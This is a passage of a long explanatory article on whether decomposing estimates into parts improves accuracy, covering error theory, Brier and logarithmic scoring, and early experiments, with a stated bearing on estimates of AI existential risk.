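# Does breaking an estimate into parts make it more accurate? The research record and its bearing on AI existential risk estimates

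## What decomposition is and how its accuracy is scored

In judgmental decomposition, a person breaks a quantity or event that is hard to judge into parts, judges each part separately, and combines the judgments by arithmetic. The alternative is a direct estimate, a single judgment of the whole. Businesses decompose sales forecasts, engineers decompose the risk of accidents at nuclear plants, and several writers have multiplied judged probabilities to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence. Psychologists and forecasters have tested on and off since the 1970s whether decomposed estimates are more accurate than direct ones.

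Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) describe one of the early tests in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They asked students at the Wharton School how many packs of Polaroid colour film people in the United States used in 1970. Some students guessed the total directly. The others answered only six smaller questions, from which the researchers could compute a total. The six parts below are from the experiment, but the answers are invented to show the arithmetic.

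| Part to judge | Invented answer | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| US population in 1970 | 200 million | 200 million people |
| People in the average family | 4 | 50 million families |
| Share of families owning a camera | 80% | 40 million families |
| Share of those owning a Polaroid | 25% | 10 million families |
| Packs per Polaroid owner that year | 6 | 60 million packs |
| Share of Polaroid film in colour | 70% | 42 million colour packs |

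The true figure, from Polaroid's annual reports, was 51 million, so our invented respondent's estimate is about 18% too low. That is close for someone who may not have known whether the answer was nearer to one million or one billion.

The accuracy of a decomposed estimate depends a good deal on who chooses the parts. Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the breakdowns before any of them knew the true answers. They looked for parts of roughly equal importance about which students would have decent general knowledge, and they relied heavily on percentages, which must fall between 0 and 100. A percentage can still be wrong by a large factor, since answering 1% when the truth is 10% makes the product ten times smaller. The researchers asked the other students for direct estimates but left them free to break the problem up themselves. Few of these students wrote down any calculations,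 so they probably did guess directly, though some may have broken the problem up in their heads.

### Four forms

The film question is a multiplicative decomposition, a breakdown whose parts one multiplies. (Dividing by family size is the same as multiplying by families per person.) In general, for a target T with parts x₁ to xₙ:

T = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) quotes a standard illustration from a 2006 review of judgmental forecasting, to which the numbers here are an invented addition:

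Sales = market size × market share
= 2,000,000 units × 15% = 300,000 units

One can reach the same target by adding. This is segmentation:

T = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Sales = northern region + western region + central region
= 120,000 + 80,000 + 100,000 = 300,000 units

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) uses "decomposition" only for the multiplicative kind, while others use it for both multiplicative and additive breakdowns. Real breakdowns often mix the two. To estimate American tobacco production, Armstrong and colleagues had students judge, for cigarettes, pipes, cigars and chewing tobacco, how many people used the product, how much they used, and how much of it made a pound. The full estimate, which added the four amounts and allowed for exports, took fourteen judgments.

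The other two forms apply to the probabilities of events. Conditioned assessment, the subject of *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), brings in a related event. One judges how likely the target A is under each of several circumstances B₁ to Bₙ, exactly one of which must hold, and averages the answers, weighting each by how likely its circumstance is:

P(A) = P(B₁) × P(A given B₁) + … + P(Bₙ) × P(A given Bₙ)

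Tsun, in *Independence*, a chapter of university course notes on probability, has a neat example. One coin lands heads 30% of the time and another 90%. Somebody picks one of them at random and flips it three times. The chance of three heads is:

P(three heads) = ½ × 0.3³ + ½ × 0.9³
= 0.0135 + 0.3645 = 0.378

The same method works for quantities, using conditional averages instead of conditional probabilities. For example, a company can forecast its sales by estimating expected sales if a rival enters the market and if it does not, multiplying each estimate by the probability of that case, and adding the results.

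Last comes the probability chain, a product of probabilities in which one judges each step on the assumption that all earlier steps have happened. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Niplav's example has four steps and asks whether the narrator's wife will get bread from the bakery today. She must remember (0.75), the car must work (0.99), the bakery must be open (0.7) and it must still have bread (0.9), each judged on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

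P(bread) = 0.75 × 0.99 × 0.7 × 0.9
= 0.47, roughly

Most well-known estimates of AI risk take this last form, whereas the answer to the film question is a count in the tens of millions. Success at one kind of task is weak evidence of success at the other.

### The chain rule is not in dispute

The formula for a probability chain follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Applying the definition again, with "A and B" as one event and C as the other, gives the three-step formula, and longer chains follow the same way. Tsun also points out that the events can be taken in any order. Three events have six possible orders, and all six must give the same product. If a person's answer changes with the order, at least one of their judgments is inconsistent with the others.

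The theorem does require each probability in the chain to be the chance of an event given the events before it. In the two-coin example, the chance of heads on any single flip is 0.6 before anyone knows which coin is in play. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives 0.216, far below the correct 0.378, because it treats the flips as unrelated. A first head makes it more likely that the 90% coin is in play, so the chance of a second head rises to 0.75, and after two heads the chance of a third is 0.84. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 gives exactly 0.378, the same answer that conditioned assessment gave.

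People who disagree about a probability chain are therefore disagreeing about the judgments that go into it. Someone may write down 0.6 three times without imagining that the earlier steps had happened. The choice of steps is also a judgment. If the bakery is within walking distance, the car isn't necessary, and a chain that includes it comes out too low however well one judges the chance of a breakdown.

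### Scoring an estimate of a quantity

Most experiments on quantities use the error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1. The invented estimate of 42 million packs scores 51/42, or about 1.2, while direct guesses of 5 million and 500 million would each score about 10. Armstrong and colleagues, who called it the accuracy ratio, chose it because it let them compare questions of very different size and is symmetrical, so nobody gains by shading an answer up or down. Percentage error is not symmetrical, because a positive estimate is always less than 100% too low but can be thousands of per cent too high.

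Sets of error ratios often include a few very large values, which can dominate an ordinary average. Suppose five people score 2, 2, 5, 5 and 1,000. Their ordinary average is about 203, which is far from every one of their scores. The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, which is 10. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and converting back gives the same result. On the logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of 100 counts twice as much as an error of a factor of 10, whereas in an ordinary average it counts ten times as much. MacGregor and Armstrong report geometric means for this sort of reason, and ran their significance tests on the logarithms. Armstrong and colleagues had used the median, which is 5 in this example.

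The score also depends on whether researchers average the guesses before or after scoring them. If the truth is 50 million and two people guess 5 million and 500 million, each has an error ratio of 10. Yet the geometric mean of their guesses is 50 million, so the pair gets a perfect score. When MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier experiments, they scored the pooled guesses of groups in one and the guesses of individuals in the other, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable.

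### Scoring a probability

None of this works for a single event, which either happens or does not. The usual measure is the Brier score, after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. One records the outcome x as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts it from the forecast probability p, squares the difference, and averages over all n forecasts:

Brier score = [(p₁ − x₁)² + … + (pₙ − xₙ)²] / n

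A lower Brier score is better. Forecasts of 80% for something that happens and 30% for something that does not have squared errors of 0.04 and 0.09, which average 0.065. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its scores are double the modern ones. On that scale, ten real rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

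Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the difference between forecast and outcome rewards people for stating the probability they believe. Someone who correctly thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70% and a worse score, 0.30, by saying 100%. If the difference were not squared, saying 100% would have the better expected score, 0.30, compared with 0.42 for saying 70%.

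Calibration, a narrower notion, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so it can't be judged from a single forecast. In *Calibration of probabilities*, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) point out that a person who gives a proposition a 0.7 chance of being true has not made a mistake just because it turns out to be false. But if a person gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the assessments.

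Poor calibration is one of the things that raise a Brier score. In Kolassa's example of 64 forecasts with a score of 0.199, miscalibration adds only 0.012. Events given a 75% chance, for instance, happened 9 times out of 12. The difficulty of predicting the events adds 0.249, and resolution, the forecasts' success in separating likelier events from less likely ones, subtracts 0.061. A forecaster who always gives the average frequency has perfect calibration and no resolution. This matters for decomposition because a method that made every probability too low would worsen calibration but keep the forecasts in the same order, and so preserve much of their usefulness.

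For very small probabilities, the Brier score is close to useless. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a forecaster puts it at 0.01%. The forecast is too low by a factor of 100, but its expected score is only about 0.0001 worse than that of a correct forecast, a difference too small to detect in a test of ordinary size. Where statistics give a true frequency, one can use the error ratio instead. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the chance that a person in the United States will die of botulism next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. AI catastrophe has no such frequency, so the error ratio can't be used to score estimates of its probability.

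### Why people expected it to work

In its modern form, the idea belongs to decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. In his 1968 book *Decision Analysis*, Howard Raiffa summed up the field's approach as "divide and conquer", which meant splitting a complex problem into simpler ones, thinking those through, and joining the results by logic. Early advocates gave several reasons why this should make estimates more accurate as well as better organized.

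One reason decomposition can help is that the parts may be easier to estimate than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong imagine asking people for the yearly circulation of a proposed magazine about raising exotic animals. Most will answer that they have no idea, yet the same people would reject both 100 million and anything under 1,000. They know more than they think, and breaking the estimate into parts helps them use that knowledge. But whether the parts are easier has to be checked, because parts that seem easy may not be. In one of MacGregor and Armstrong's own problems, they assumed people would know the population of the United States, but the median guess was wrong by a factor of almost two. A later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, says to decompose only if you can estimate the parts more accurately, or more confidently, than the target. *On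 the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns more bluntly that dogmatic decomposition at the expense of conceptual simplicity may produce worse answers than unaided judgment.

People are also bad at combining probabilities in their heads. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black. With chances of 0.595, 0.354 and 0.707, for example, the answer is 0.149. Fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept their answers at or below the chance of the least likely spinner, and as a group they greatly overestimated. Doing the multiplication on paper fixes this error. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence similarly advises analysts to put a decomposed problem on paper, which it calls externalization. This helps only with combining the probabilities.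 Forecasters still have to estimate the probability of each step, which they can't measure as they could a spinner's.

The remaining reason is statistical. Armstrong and colleagues expected the errors in the parts to offset one another, making the product more accurate than those errors would suggest. This can happen only if some parts are too high and others too low. In a simple example from MacGregor and Armstrong where the errors go in the same direction, two parts that are each 20% too high make a product 44% too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

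## What error theory predicts about sums, averages and products

The effect of errors in the parts depends on how the parts are combined. In *Psychometric Investigations of Decomposition Methods in Subjective Probability Assessment*, the decision researcher Don Kleinmuntz set out to develop an "error theory" that would predict how mistakes in judged parts accumulate. Such a theory needs mostly elementary statistics, which applies to both counts and probabilities if its assumptions hold. It predicts that errors in the same direction compound when the parts are multiplied but not when they are averaged.

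### When a product beats a direct estimate

The two 20% errors in the earlier example compounded to 44% because both went in the same direction. If one part is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low, since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. Logarithms make such errors easier to follow, because they turn multiplication into addition. Write eᵢ for the logarithm of the judged value of part i divided by its true value. Then:

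log(decomposed estimate / true value) = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

With logarithms to base 10, an error of 0.3 means a factor of two and an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The absolute value of the total error is the logarithm of the error ratio, so the algebra applies directly to the scores in most experiments on quantities.

Over many people, or many attempts by one person, each log error has an average, the bias bᵢ, and a scatter around that average, the standard deviation σᵢ. The errors in two parts may also have a correlation ρᵢⱼ, which is 1 if they rise and fall in step and 0 if they are unrelated. The expected squared error of the product is then:

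(b₁ + … + bₙ)² + (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) + 2 × (sum of ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs)

A direct estimate with bias b and standard deviation σ has an expected squared error of b² + σ². Decomposition is more accurate, on average, when its own expected squared error is smaller than this.

This example assumes three parts, each estimated without bias and with a standard deviation of 0.3, so people are typically wrong by a factor of two on each. Direct estimates of the same target are assumed to have a standard deviation of 0.6, or a factor of four. The last column also assumes that the log errors are normally distributed.

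| Method | Standard deviation (log₁₀) | As a factor | Geometric mean error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.60 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Three parts, independent errors | 0.52 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Three parts, correlation 0.5 | 0.73 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| Three parts, correlation 1 | 0.90 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Decomposition beats a direct estimate only if the errors in the parts are independent or nearly so. Its advantage disappears once the correlation between them reaches one-sixth. Bias can also cancel the advantage. If the errors are independent but people overestimate each of the three parts by about 26% (0.1 on the base-10 log scale), the biases add up to 0.3, and the product is no more accurate than an unbiased direct estimate.

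Armstrong and colleagues' hope that errors in the parts would offset one another is therefore right only up to a point. Independent errors do partly cancel, but their total still grows with the square root of the number of parts, so the product is noisier than any one of them. A gain has to come from parts that are a good deal easier to judge than the whole. For n parts with equal standard deviations, equal correlations ρ and no bias, each part's standard deviation must be smaller than that of the direct estimate divided by

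√(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With six parts, as in the Polaroid question, decomposition reduces random error if the standard deviation of each part's error is less than 41% of the direct estimate's when the errors are independent, or less than 22% when their correlation is 0.5.

This may explain why MacGregor and Armstrong expected multiplication to help with extreme and uncertain values and not with others. If direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 30, a standard deviation of about 1.5, multiplying the three parts in the table is more accurate than guessing directly, even when the parts' errors are perfectly correlated. If direct guesses are typically within a factor of 1.6, a standard deviation of 0.2, multiplying the same parts is less accurate even when their errors are independent. The formula depends on how uncertain a number is, not how large, so there is little to gain by breaking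 up a number that is huge but well known.

Correlated errors arise easily when the same person estimates every part. Someone who thinks American families in 1970 were richer than they were will probably overestimate both the share who owned a camera and the amount of film each owner bought. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that multiplicative decomposition is especially sensitive to correlated errors. Errors can also be negatively correlated, for instance if a person who has overestimated the number of owners senses that the total is getting too high and lowers the film per owner. That would make the total more accurate, although the person would be partly estimating it directly.

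### Sums are more forgiving

In segmentation, the errors add in their ordinary units. Suppose a company has four sales regions that each sell 75,000 units, and the error in each region's forecast has a standard deviation of 20%, or 15,000 units. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total error is 15,000 × √4 = 30,000 units, or 10% of the 300,000 units sold. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is about 16%, and with perfect correlation it is 20%. The total's percentage error is therefore at most as large as that of the parts, whereas multiplying four such forecasts would give a larger percentage error than any of them had.

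Cho's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, summarizes a similar argument that J. Scott Armstrong made in 1985. For a target made of two segments, the variance of the total is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance. Armstrong concluded that segmenting should improve accuracy when the segments are relatively independent, are of similar importance, and come with valid and reliable information. Similar importance matters because the error in one large segment can dominate the total. If one region sells 270,000 units and three others sell 10,000 each, independent errors of 20% in the regional estimates leave the total with an error of 18%, because the large region accounts for 90% of sales.

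The calculations here assume that regional forecasts are as accurate, in percentage terms, as a direct forecast of the total. Regional forecasts will often be less accurate. For example, a manager may know last year's national sales but have only a vague idea of how they divide by region.

### Averages over circumstances

Conditioned assessment is a weighted average, and it gains from averaging in the same way. Suppose two circumstances are equally likely, and that one knows this for certain. A person judges the probability of the target under each, with independent errors of standard deviation s. The error variance of the answer is:

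(½)²s² + (½)²s² = s²/2

Averaging two conditional judgments with independent errors gives an answer with half the variance of each judgment. If each has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the answer has one of about 7. If the errors have correlation ρ, the variance is s²(1 + ρ)/2, where s is the standard deviation of each judgment. This rises to s², the variance of a single judgment, when the correlation is perfect. With independent errors, the conditional judgments can have a standard deviation up to 41% higher than a direct estimate's before their average becomes noisier than the direct estimate.

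Real weights are seldom known for certain. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) allows for errors in both the weights and the conditional probabilities. Its model treats each stated probability as a "true score" plus a random error, an approach borrowed from psychological test theory. Errors in the weights may be correlated with one another, and so may errors in the conditional probabilities, but in the model's main formula, as Cho reports it, the errors in the weights are unrelated to those in the conditional probabilities.

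For two circumstances with weights w and 1 − w, the formula becomes fairly short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true scores of the conditional probabilities, τ₁ and τ₂ the standard deviations of the errors in judging them (here independent), and σ the standard deviation of the error in w. Any error in one weight is an equal and opposite error in the other. Then:

error variance = w²τ₁² + (1 − w)²τ₂² + (p₁ − p₂)²σ² + σ²(τ₁² + τ₂²)

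The first two terms are the averaging already described. The third comes from errors in the weights, and it grows as the gap between the two cases widens. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of entering the market, and every judgment, including that one, has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the company has a 60% chance of missing its sales target when the rival enters and a 40% chance when it does not, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 7.5 points. If the two chances are 80% and 20%, the standard deviation rises to 9.4 points, only slightly better than the 10 points of a direct estimate.

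But a circumstance that matters a great deal may also make the conditional judgments easier. If the errors in the 80% and 20% fall to 5 points each, the standard deviation of the answer falls to 7 points, and nearly three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the error in the weight. Time would then be better spent thinking more about the rival than about sales.

Ravinder and colleagues measured the benefit as the percentage change in random error compared with direct assessment. In the 60/40 example, that would be a 25% reduction. According to Cho, they found that the reduction can be considerable, particularly when people can judge the components more precisely than the target, and that adding components helps only up to a point. The model covers how consistent an estimate is, which is only one part of its accuracy. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* later tested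 both consistency and accuracy.

Kleinmuntz addressed the wider problem in a working paper, *Decomposition and the control of errors in decision analytic models* (1988). In a 1990 work that Cho cites, Kleinmuntz argued that the same analysis extends to almost any linear model that can be written as a weighted average, and that such models are particularly good at controlling random errors. Ravinder and Kleinmuntz (1991), in *Random Error in Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, applied this analysis to ratings of how desirable an option is, where a person scores each attribute separately and a formula weights and adds the scores. These results don't apply to a product of probabilities, which is not an average of its parts.

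Cho tested the prediction about ratings. People rated six hypothetical jobs at four levels of detail, from a single overall score to scores on twelve specific attributes, and rated them again two weeks later. More detail brought the scores from the two sessions closer together, with smaller gains at each further level, much as the theory predicts. But the correlation between the two sessions' scores did not improve significantly. This may be because an average of many scores tends to fall near the middle of the scale for good and bad jobs alike, so the scores change less between sessions without distinguishing the jobs any better. The ratings had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether more detail made them more accurate.

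### How many circumstances to consider

If the weights are known and the conditional errors are independent, n equally likely circumstances give an error variance of s²/n. This formula overstates the precision gained by imagining many circumstances, because it holds s fixed even though people will judge the circumstances less well as they become narrower and stranger. With a hundred circumstances, it implies an estimate ten times as precise as with one.

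Andradóttir and Bier (1997), in *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting*, objected that earlier analyses assumed three things stay constant as the number of conditioning events (the circumstances) increases: how informative the events are, how precisely people estimate the target under each, and how precisely they estimate the events' probabilities. They call this assumption unreasonable and, for some of the parameters, mathematically impossible. They say the values are likely to change significantly even with only a few events.

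Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation of each conditional judgment is 10 points with two circumstances, 11 with four and 20 with ten. If the weights are known and the errors are independent, the averages have standard deviations of 7.1, 5.5 and 6.3 points, so four circumstances work best. When Andradóttir and Bier modelled how the parameters might change, they found cases where decomposition is never worth doing, cases where it always is, and cases where it is worth doing only near the best number of events. Which case applies depends on how quickly the judgments deteriorate, and a forecaster would have to find that out by experiment.

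The choice of circumstances matters as well as the number. Andradóttir and Bier (1998), in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*, modelled when highly informative events are preferable to less informative ones. When people can judge the events' probabilities reasonably precisely, the results agree with conventional wisdom in decision analysis and resemble the rules for stratified sampling, in which a pollster divides a population into groups and samples each of them. Just as a good stratum contains people who are much alike, a good set of circumstances leaves little doubt about the target once one knows which of them holds. Precision matters because, as in the 80/20 example, an informative set of circumstances with badly judged weights moves the difficulty from estimating the target to judging the weights.

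### Probability chains

A probability chain is a product, so its relative errors accumulate like those of any other product. But unlike the factors in an estimate of a count, each probability is at most 1, so the product shrinks as the chain grows, and the absolute error can shrink with it.

Suppose each step has a true probability of 0.8, and people estimate each with an independent, unbiased error of standard deviation 0.1. The relative standard deviation of one estimate, r, is 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%. The product of n such estimates has a relative standard deviation of √[(1 + r²)ⁿ − 1], which is close to r√n when r is small.

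| Steps of 0.8 | True product | Absolute error (standard deviation) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.100 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.114 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.112 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.093 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 41% |

The five-step chain has an absolute error of about 0.09, slightly less than that of each judgment in it, but its relative error is more than twice as large as theirs. The lower absolute error is reassuring to someone who cares about the difference between 33% and 42%. Relative error matters more to someone who has to multiply the result by a number of lives or dollars.

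Errors in the same direction are worse here too. If every step in the five-step chain is 0.1 too low, the answer is 0.7⁵ = 0.17, about half the true value. If every step is 0.1 too high, it is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. One possible source of shared error is compression, the tendency of judged probabilities to lie closer to 50% than the true frequencies do. An error of the same size distorts the product more when the steps are unlikely. Five steps with a probability of 0.2 each multiply to 0.00032, but estimating each at 0.1 gives 0.00001, which is too low by a factor of 32.

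Errors in the step probabilities can be correlated even when each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, as the chain rule requires. The rule accounts for dependence between events, not dependence between judgments. The spinners in Fischhoff's experiment stop independently, yet a person who tends to overrate small chances could misjudge all of them in the same direction. Errors can also be unrelated when the events are dependent, as when a person correctly allows for how one event changes the odds of the next but makes separate mistakes about the two.

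### How the Brier score can hide a large relative error

Suppose the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster says p. The expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for a wrong probability, which equals the square of the absolute error. For the chain of five unlikely steps, an answer too low by a factor of 32 has a penalty of about one ten-millionth.

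The Brier score can also rank what most people would call the worse forecast higher. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, consider an event with a probability of 0.001, comparable to one estimate of the chance of a strong earthquake around L'Aquila, in Italy, in the days before one struck. A forecast of zero is wrong by only 0.001, so it gets a better expected score than any forecast above 0.002. It therefore ranks above a forecast of 0.0021, which is about twice the true probability, even though a forecast of zero means that the earthquake is impossible.

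The logarithmic score is the usual alternative. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log p if the event happens, log(1 − p) if it does not

A higher logarithmic score is better, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity if the event happens. For small probabilities, this score responds to relative errors. If an event has a true chance of 1%, the earlier forecast of 0.01% does very slightly better on the Brier score than a forecast of 2%. Their expected logarithmic penalties are 0.036 and 0.003, so the forecast that is too low by a factor of 100 does about twelve times as badly as the one that is too high by a factor of two.

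*The problem with the Brier score* goes a little too far in concluding that the Brier score cannot be trusted for choosing between two forecasts and over-encourages very small or zero probabilities. The score still rewards honest forecasts, so nobody gains by reporting zero when they believe the probability is higher. The problem arises when both forecasts are wrong, as they nearly always are in practice, and one has to decide which error is worse.

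Mixing rare events with common ones hides the problem further. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for all the others has an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows only the average frequency of the rare events, but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the common ones, scores about 0.1 and looks better. The paper recommends reporting the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together. An experiment that finds a better average Brier score for decomposed estimates of ordinary events may therefore provide very little evidence about whether long chains produce accurate small probabilities.

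But changing the score doesn't make up for a lack of data. If an event happens once in a thousand trials, a test with a hundred trials will probably not include it, and a single chance occurrence can dominate the logarithmic score. Serafini and colleagues recommend putting a confidence interval around the difference between two forecasters' scores and declaring no preference when the data are insufficient.

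### Inputs that nobody can observe

Using any of these formulas before making an estimate requires knowing the bias and scatter of each judgment, the correlations between the judgments' errors, and the bias and scatter of the direct estimate. Researchers can measure all of these for questions with known answers, such as film sales in a past year, by asking many people and comparing their answers with the truth. But one would still have to judge whether those figures apply to a different question.

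Random error is the easiest input to measure for a one-off event, since one can ask the same person the same questions again after an interval. But repetition detects only inconsistency, so a person who gives the same wrong answer twice has no measured error. In the theory of psychological tests, a "true score" is the average answer a person would give over many repetitions, and it may be far from the frequency in the world. A method can therefore fully meet the standard of Ravinder and colleagues' model and still give a very stable wrong answer. The log-error formula squares the sum of the biases before adding anything else, so with many parts a small shared bias can outweigh all the random error that repetition can detect.

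No one can observe the true probability of a one-off event, which makes it hard to decide how much weight to give different estimates of it. *The Reconciliation of Decision Analyses* discusses this problem for two analyses of the same question. Any rule for combining them must use weights that depend on the errors in each, and the paper's argument treats those errors as departures from true probabilities. Because the analyst doesn't know the true probabilities, they have to estimate the errors too, and someone who misjudges a probability may well misjudge the size of the error.

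The formulas also assume that correct judgments of the parts would combine to give the right answer. Cho, following a 1991 work by Ali Mosleh and Vicki Bier, separates errors in judging the parts from errors in the model that joins them, such as leaving out an important component, using the wrong formula or ignoring a dependency. Errors in the model are hard to identify or analyse, and both Cho's calculations and the variance formulas above leave them out. In *On Decomposition and Aggregation Error in Estimation* (1992), Mosleh and Bier give examples where a poor choice of how far to decompose causes significant inaccuracy, and note that the way the parts are recombined can also have a significant effect. In the bakery example, the probabilities were not at fault; the error was in the model, which required a car for a trip that could be walked.

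Simulation does not supply missing inputs. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the probability that an opponent will attack. For the direct estimate, they assumed that the defender knows almost nothing, which gave a variance of 0.056. For the decomposed estimate, they assigned ranges to the attacker's preferences and beliefs and simulated how often an attack would be worthwhile, which gave a variance of 0.000022. They concluded that decomposition tends to be more precise unless the direct information is very good.

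The comparison can't support that conclusion. Every run used the same ranges, and each estimate was the share of 10,000 random draws in which the attacker struck. For an undefended target the expected share is two-thirds, so its variance is (⅔ × ⅓)/10,000, or 0.000022. The small variance is therefore the simulation's sampling noise. A million draws would make it a hundred times smaller without improving anyone's judgment of the attacker.

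## Experiments on unknown quantities and the role of extreme values

According to error theory, decomposition should help when people are very unsure of a quantity but can judge its parts fairly well. Experiments can show how often that happens. Most of the favourable evidence comes from three studies, published in 1975, 1988 and 1994, in which people estimated quantities that could be looked up, mostly yearly totals for the United States. No participants estimated the probability of an event, although some of the parts were percentages.

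### Five questions for business students

Armstrong and colleagues tested 151 Wharton students in three groups of about 50. In each class, they tried to randomly assign half the students to give direct estimates and half to answer the smaller questions. The researchers ranked the five questions, including the Polaroid one, from easy to hard. They also asked six other students how well they could answer the questions, which produced the same ranking. The table gives the median error ratios for groups 1, 2 and 3. Group 1 answered only three of the five questions.

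| Question, from easy to hard | True answer | Direct | Decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US families, 1970 | 57 million | –, 1.3, 1.4 | –, 1.3, 1.2 |
| High school dropouts, 1969 | 2.69 million | 5.3, 5.4, 5.9 | 2.2, 2.3, 6.0 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film, 1970 | 51 million | 21.1, 10.2, 5.1 | 2.1, 7.0, 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced, 1969 | 1.8 billion | 103.2, 18.0, 9.0 | 2.1, 7.4, 5.7 |
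| Postcards sent to a radio contest, 1972 | 66.5 million | –, 831.3, 351.0 | –, 147.8, 184.7 |

Decomposition did worse than direct estimation in only one of the 13 comparisons, the dropouts question in group 3, and significantly better in nine. It was especially good at preventing extreme errors. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

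Dividing each direct median by the decomposed one gives a typical gain of a factor of 2.7 (the geometric mean of the 13). The gain varied a lot between groups. On the three questions that everybody answered, it was about 10.6 in group 1, 2.0 in group 2 and 1.4 in group 3. Group 2 could win prizes of up to $15, which made no clear difference. Group 3 had clearer wording and the questions in reverse order, and the researchers told these students to use the full 15 minutes. With about 25 people giving each kind of estimate, some of the variation is surely chance. Still, the direct answers on film and tobacco were best in group 3, so part of the advantage of decomposition may come from making people think for longer.

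In the postcard question, one of the parts was as hard to estimate as the whole. A radio station and a chewing gum company had promised a free rock concert to the Philadelphia high school that sent in the most handwritten cards saying "Carefree Sugarless Gum". To estimate the total number of cards, students in the experiment judged the city's population, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the number of cards per participant. People can guess the first two reasonably well, but hardly anyone knows how many cards a teenager will write to win a concert. If the area had half a million high school students and a quarter of them took part, each participant would have had to write more than 500 cards to reach the true total. The median decomposed estimate was wrong by a factor of about 150 or more, though it was still better than the direct estimates.

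Armstrong and colleagues had also predicted that decomposition would help most where people knew least. They measured the benefit by subtracting the median error ratio of the decomposed estimates from that of the direct estimates, and found that it rose with the difficulty of the question in nearly every case. Subtraction exaggerates this pattern. A drop in the error ratio from 831.3 to 147.8 counts as an improvement of 683.5, and a drop from 5.4 to 2.3 counts as 3.1, but the error ratios fell by factors of 5.6 and 2.3. When the benefit is measured by these factors, the trend remains but is weaker. In group 3, for example, the postcard question improved by a factor of 1.90 and the much easier film question by 1.89.

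### The idea that large numbers are the problem

*Structuring Knowledge Retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) used 16 questions of the same general type, such as the value of imported cars sold in the United States the previous year. It also found that decomposition improved accuracy, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, who had each worked on one of the earlier studies. In 1994 they reanalyzed the data from both studies to find out which questions had produced the gains.

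They hypothesized that decomposition helps when the answer is both extreme and uncertain. Few people have a feel for the difference between 5 million and 500 million, so they may settle on a number that seems more reasonable but is much too small. A breakdown lets them work with smaller, more familiar numbers. The hypothesis does not cover huge numbers that are well known, such as the distance from the Earth to the Sun. As evidence that people have trouble with large numbers, MacGregor and Armstrong mention a misprint in the 1975 paper, which gave the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. No one caught the error in proof, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it, even though it would have meant thousands of cards from every person in Philadelphia.

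The reanalysis defined an extreme value as one with more than seven digits, or 10 million and above. For the 1988 questions, it measured uncertainty by the spread of 45 people's answers. Quantities with more digits also had more spread in their answers (a correlation of about 0.75). MacGregor and Armstrong then compared six questions that were high on both measures, such as gasoline, cigarettes and the amount of mail handled by post offices, with five that were low on both, such as the numbers of physicians and marriages. They did the same for four of the five questions from 1975. The last column below shows the direct error ratio divided by the decomposed one, so a value above 1 means that decomposition improved accuracy.

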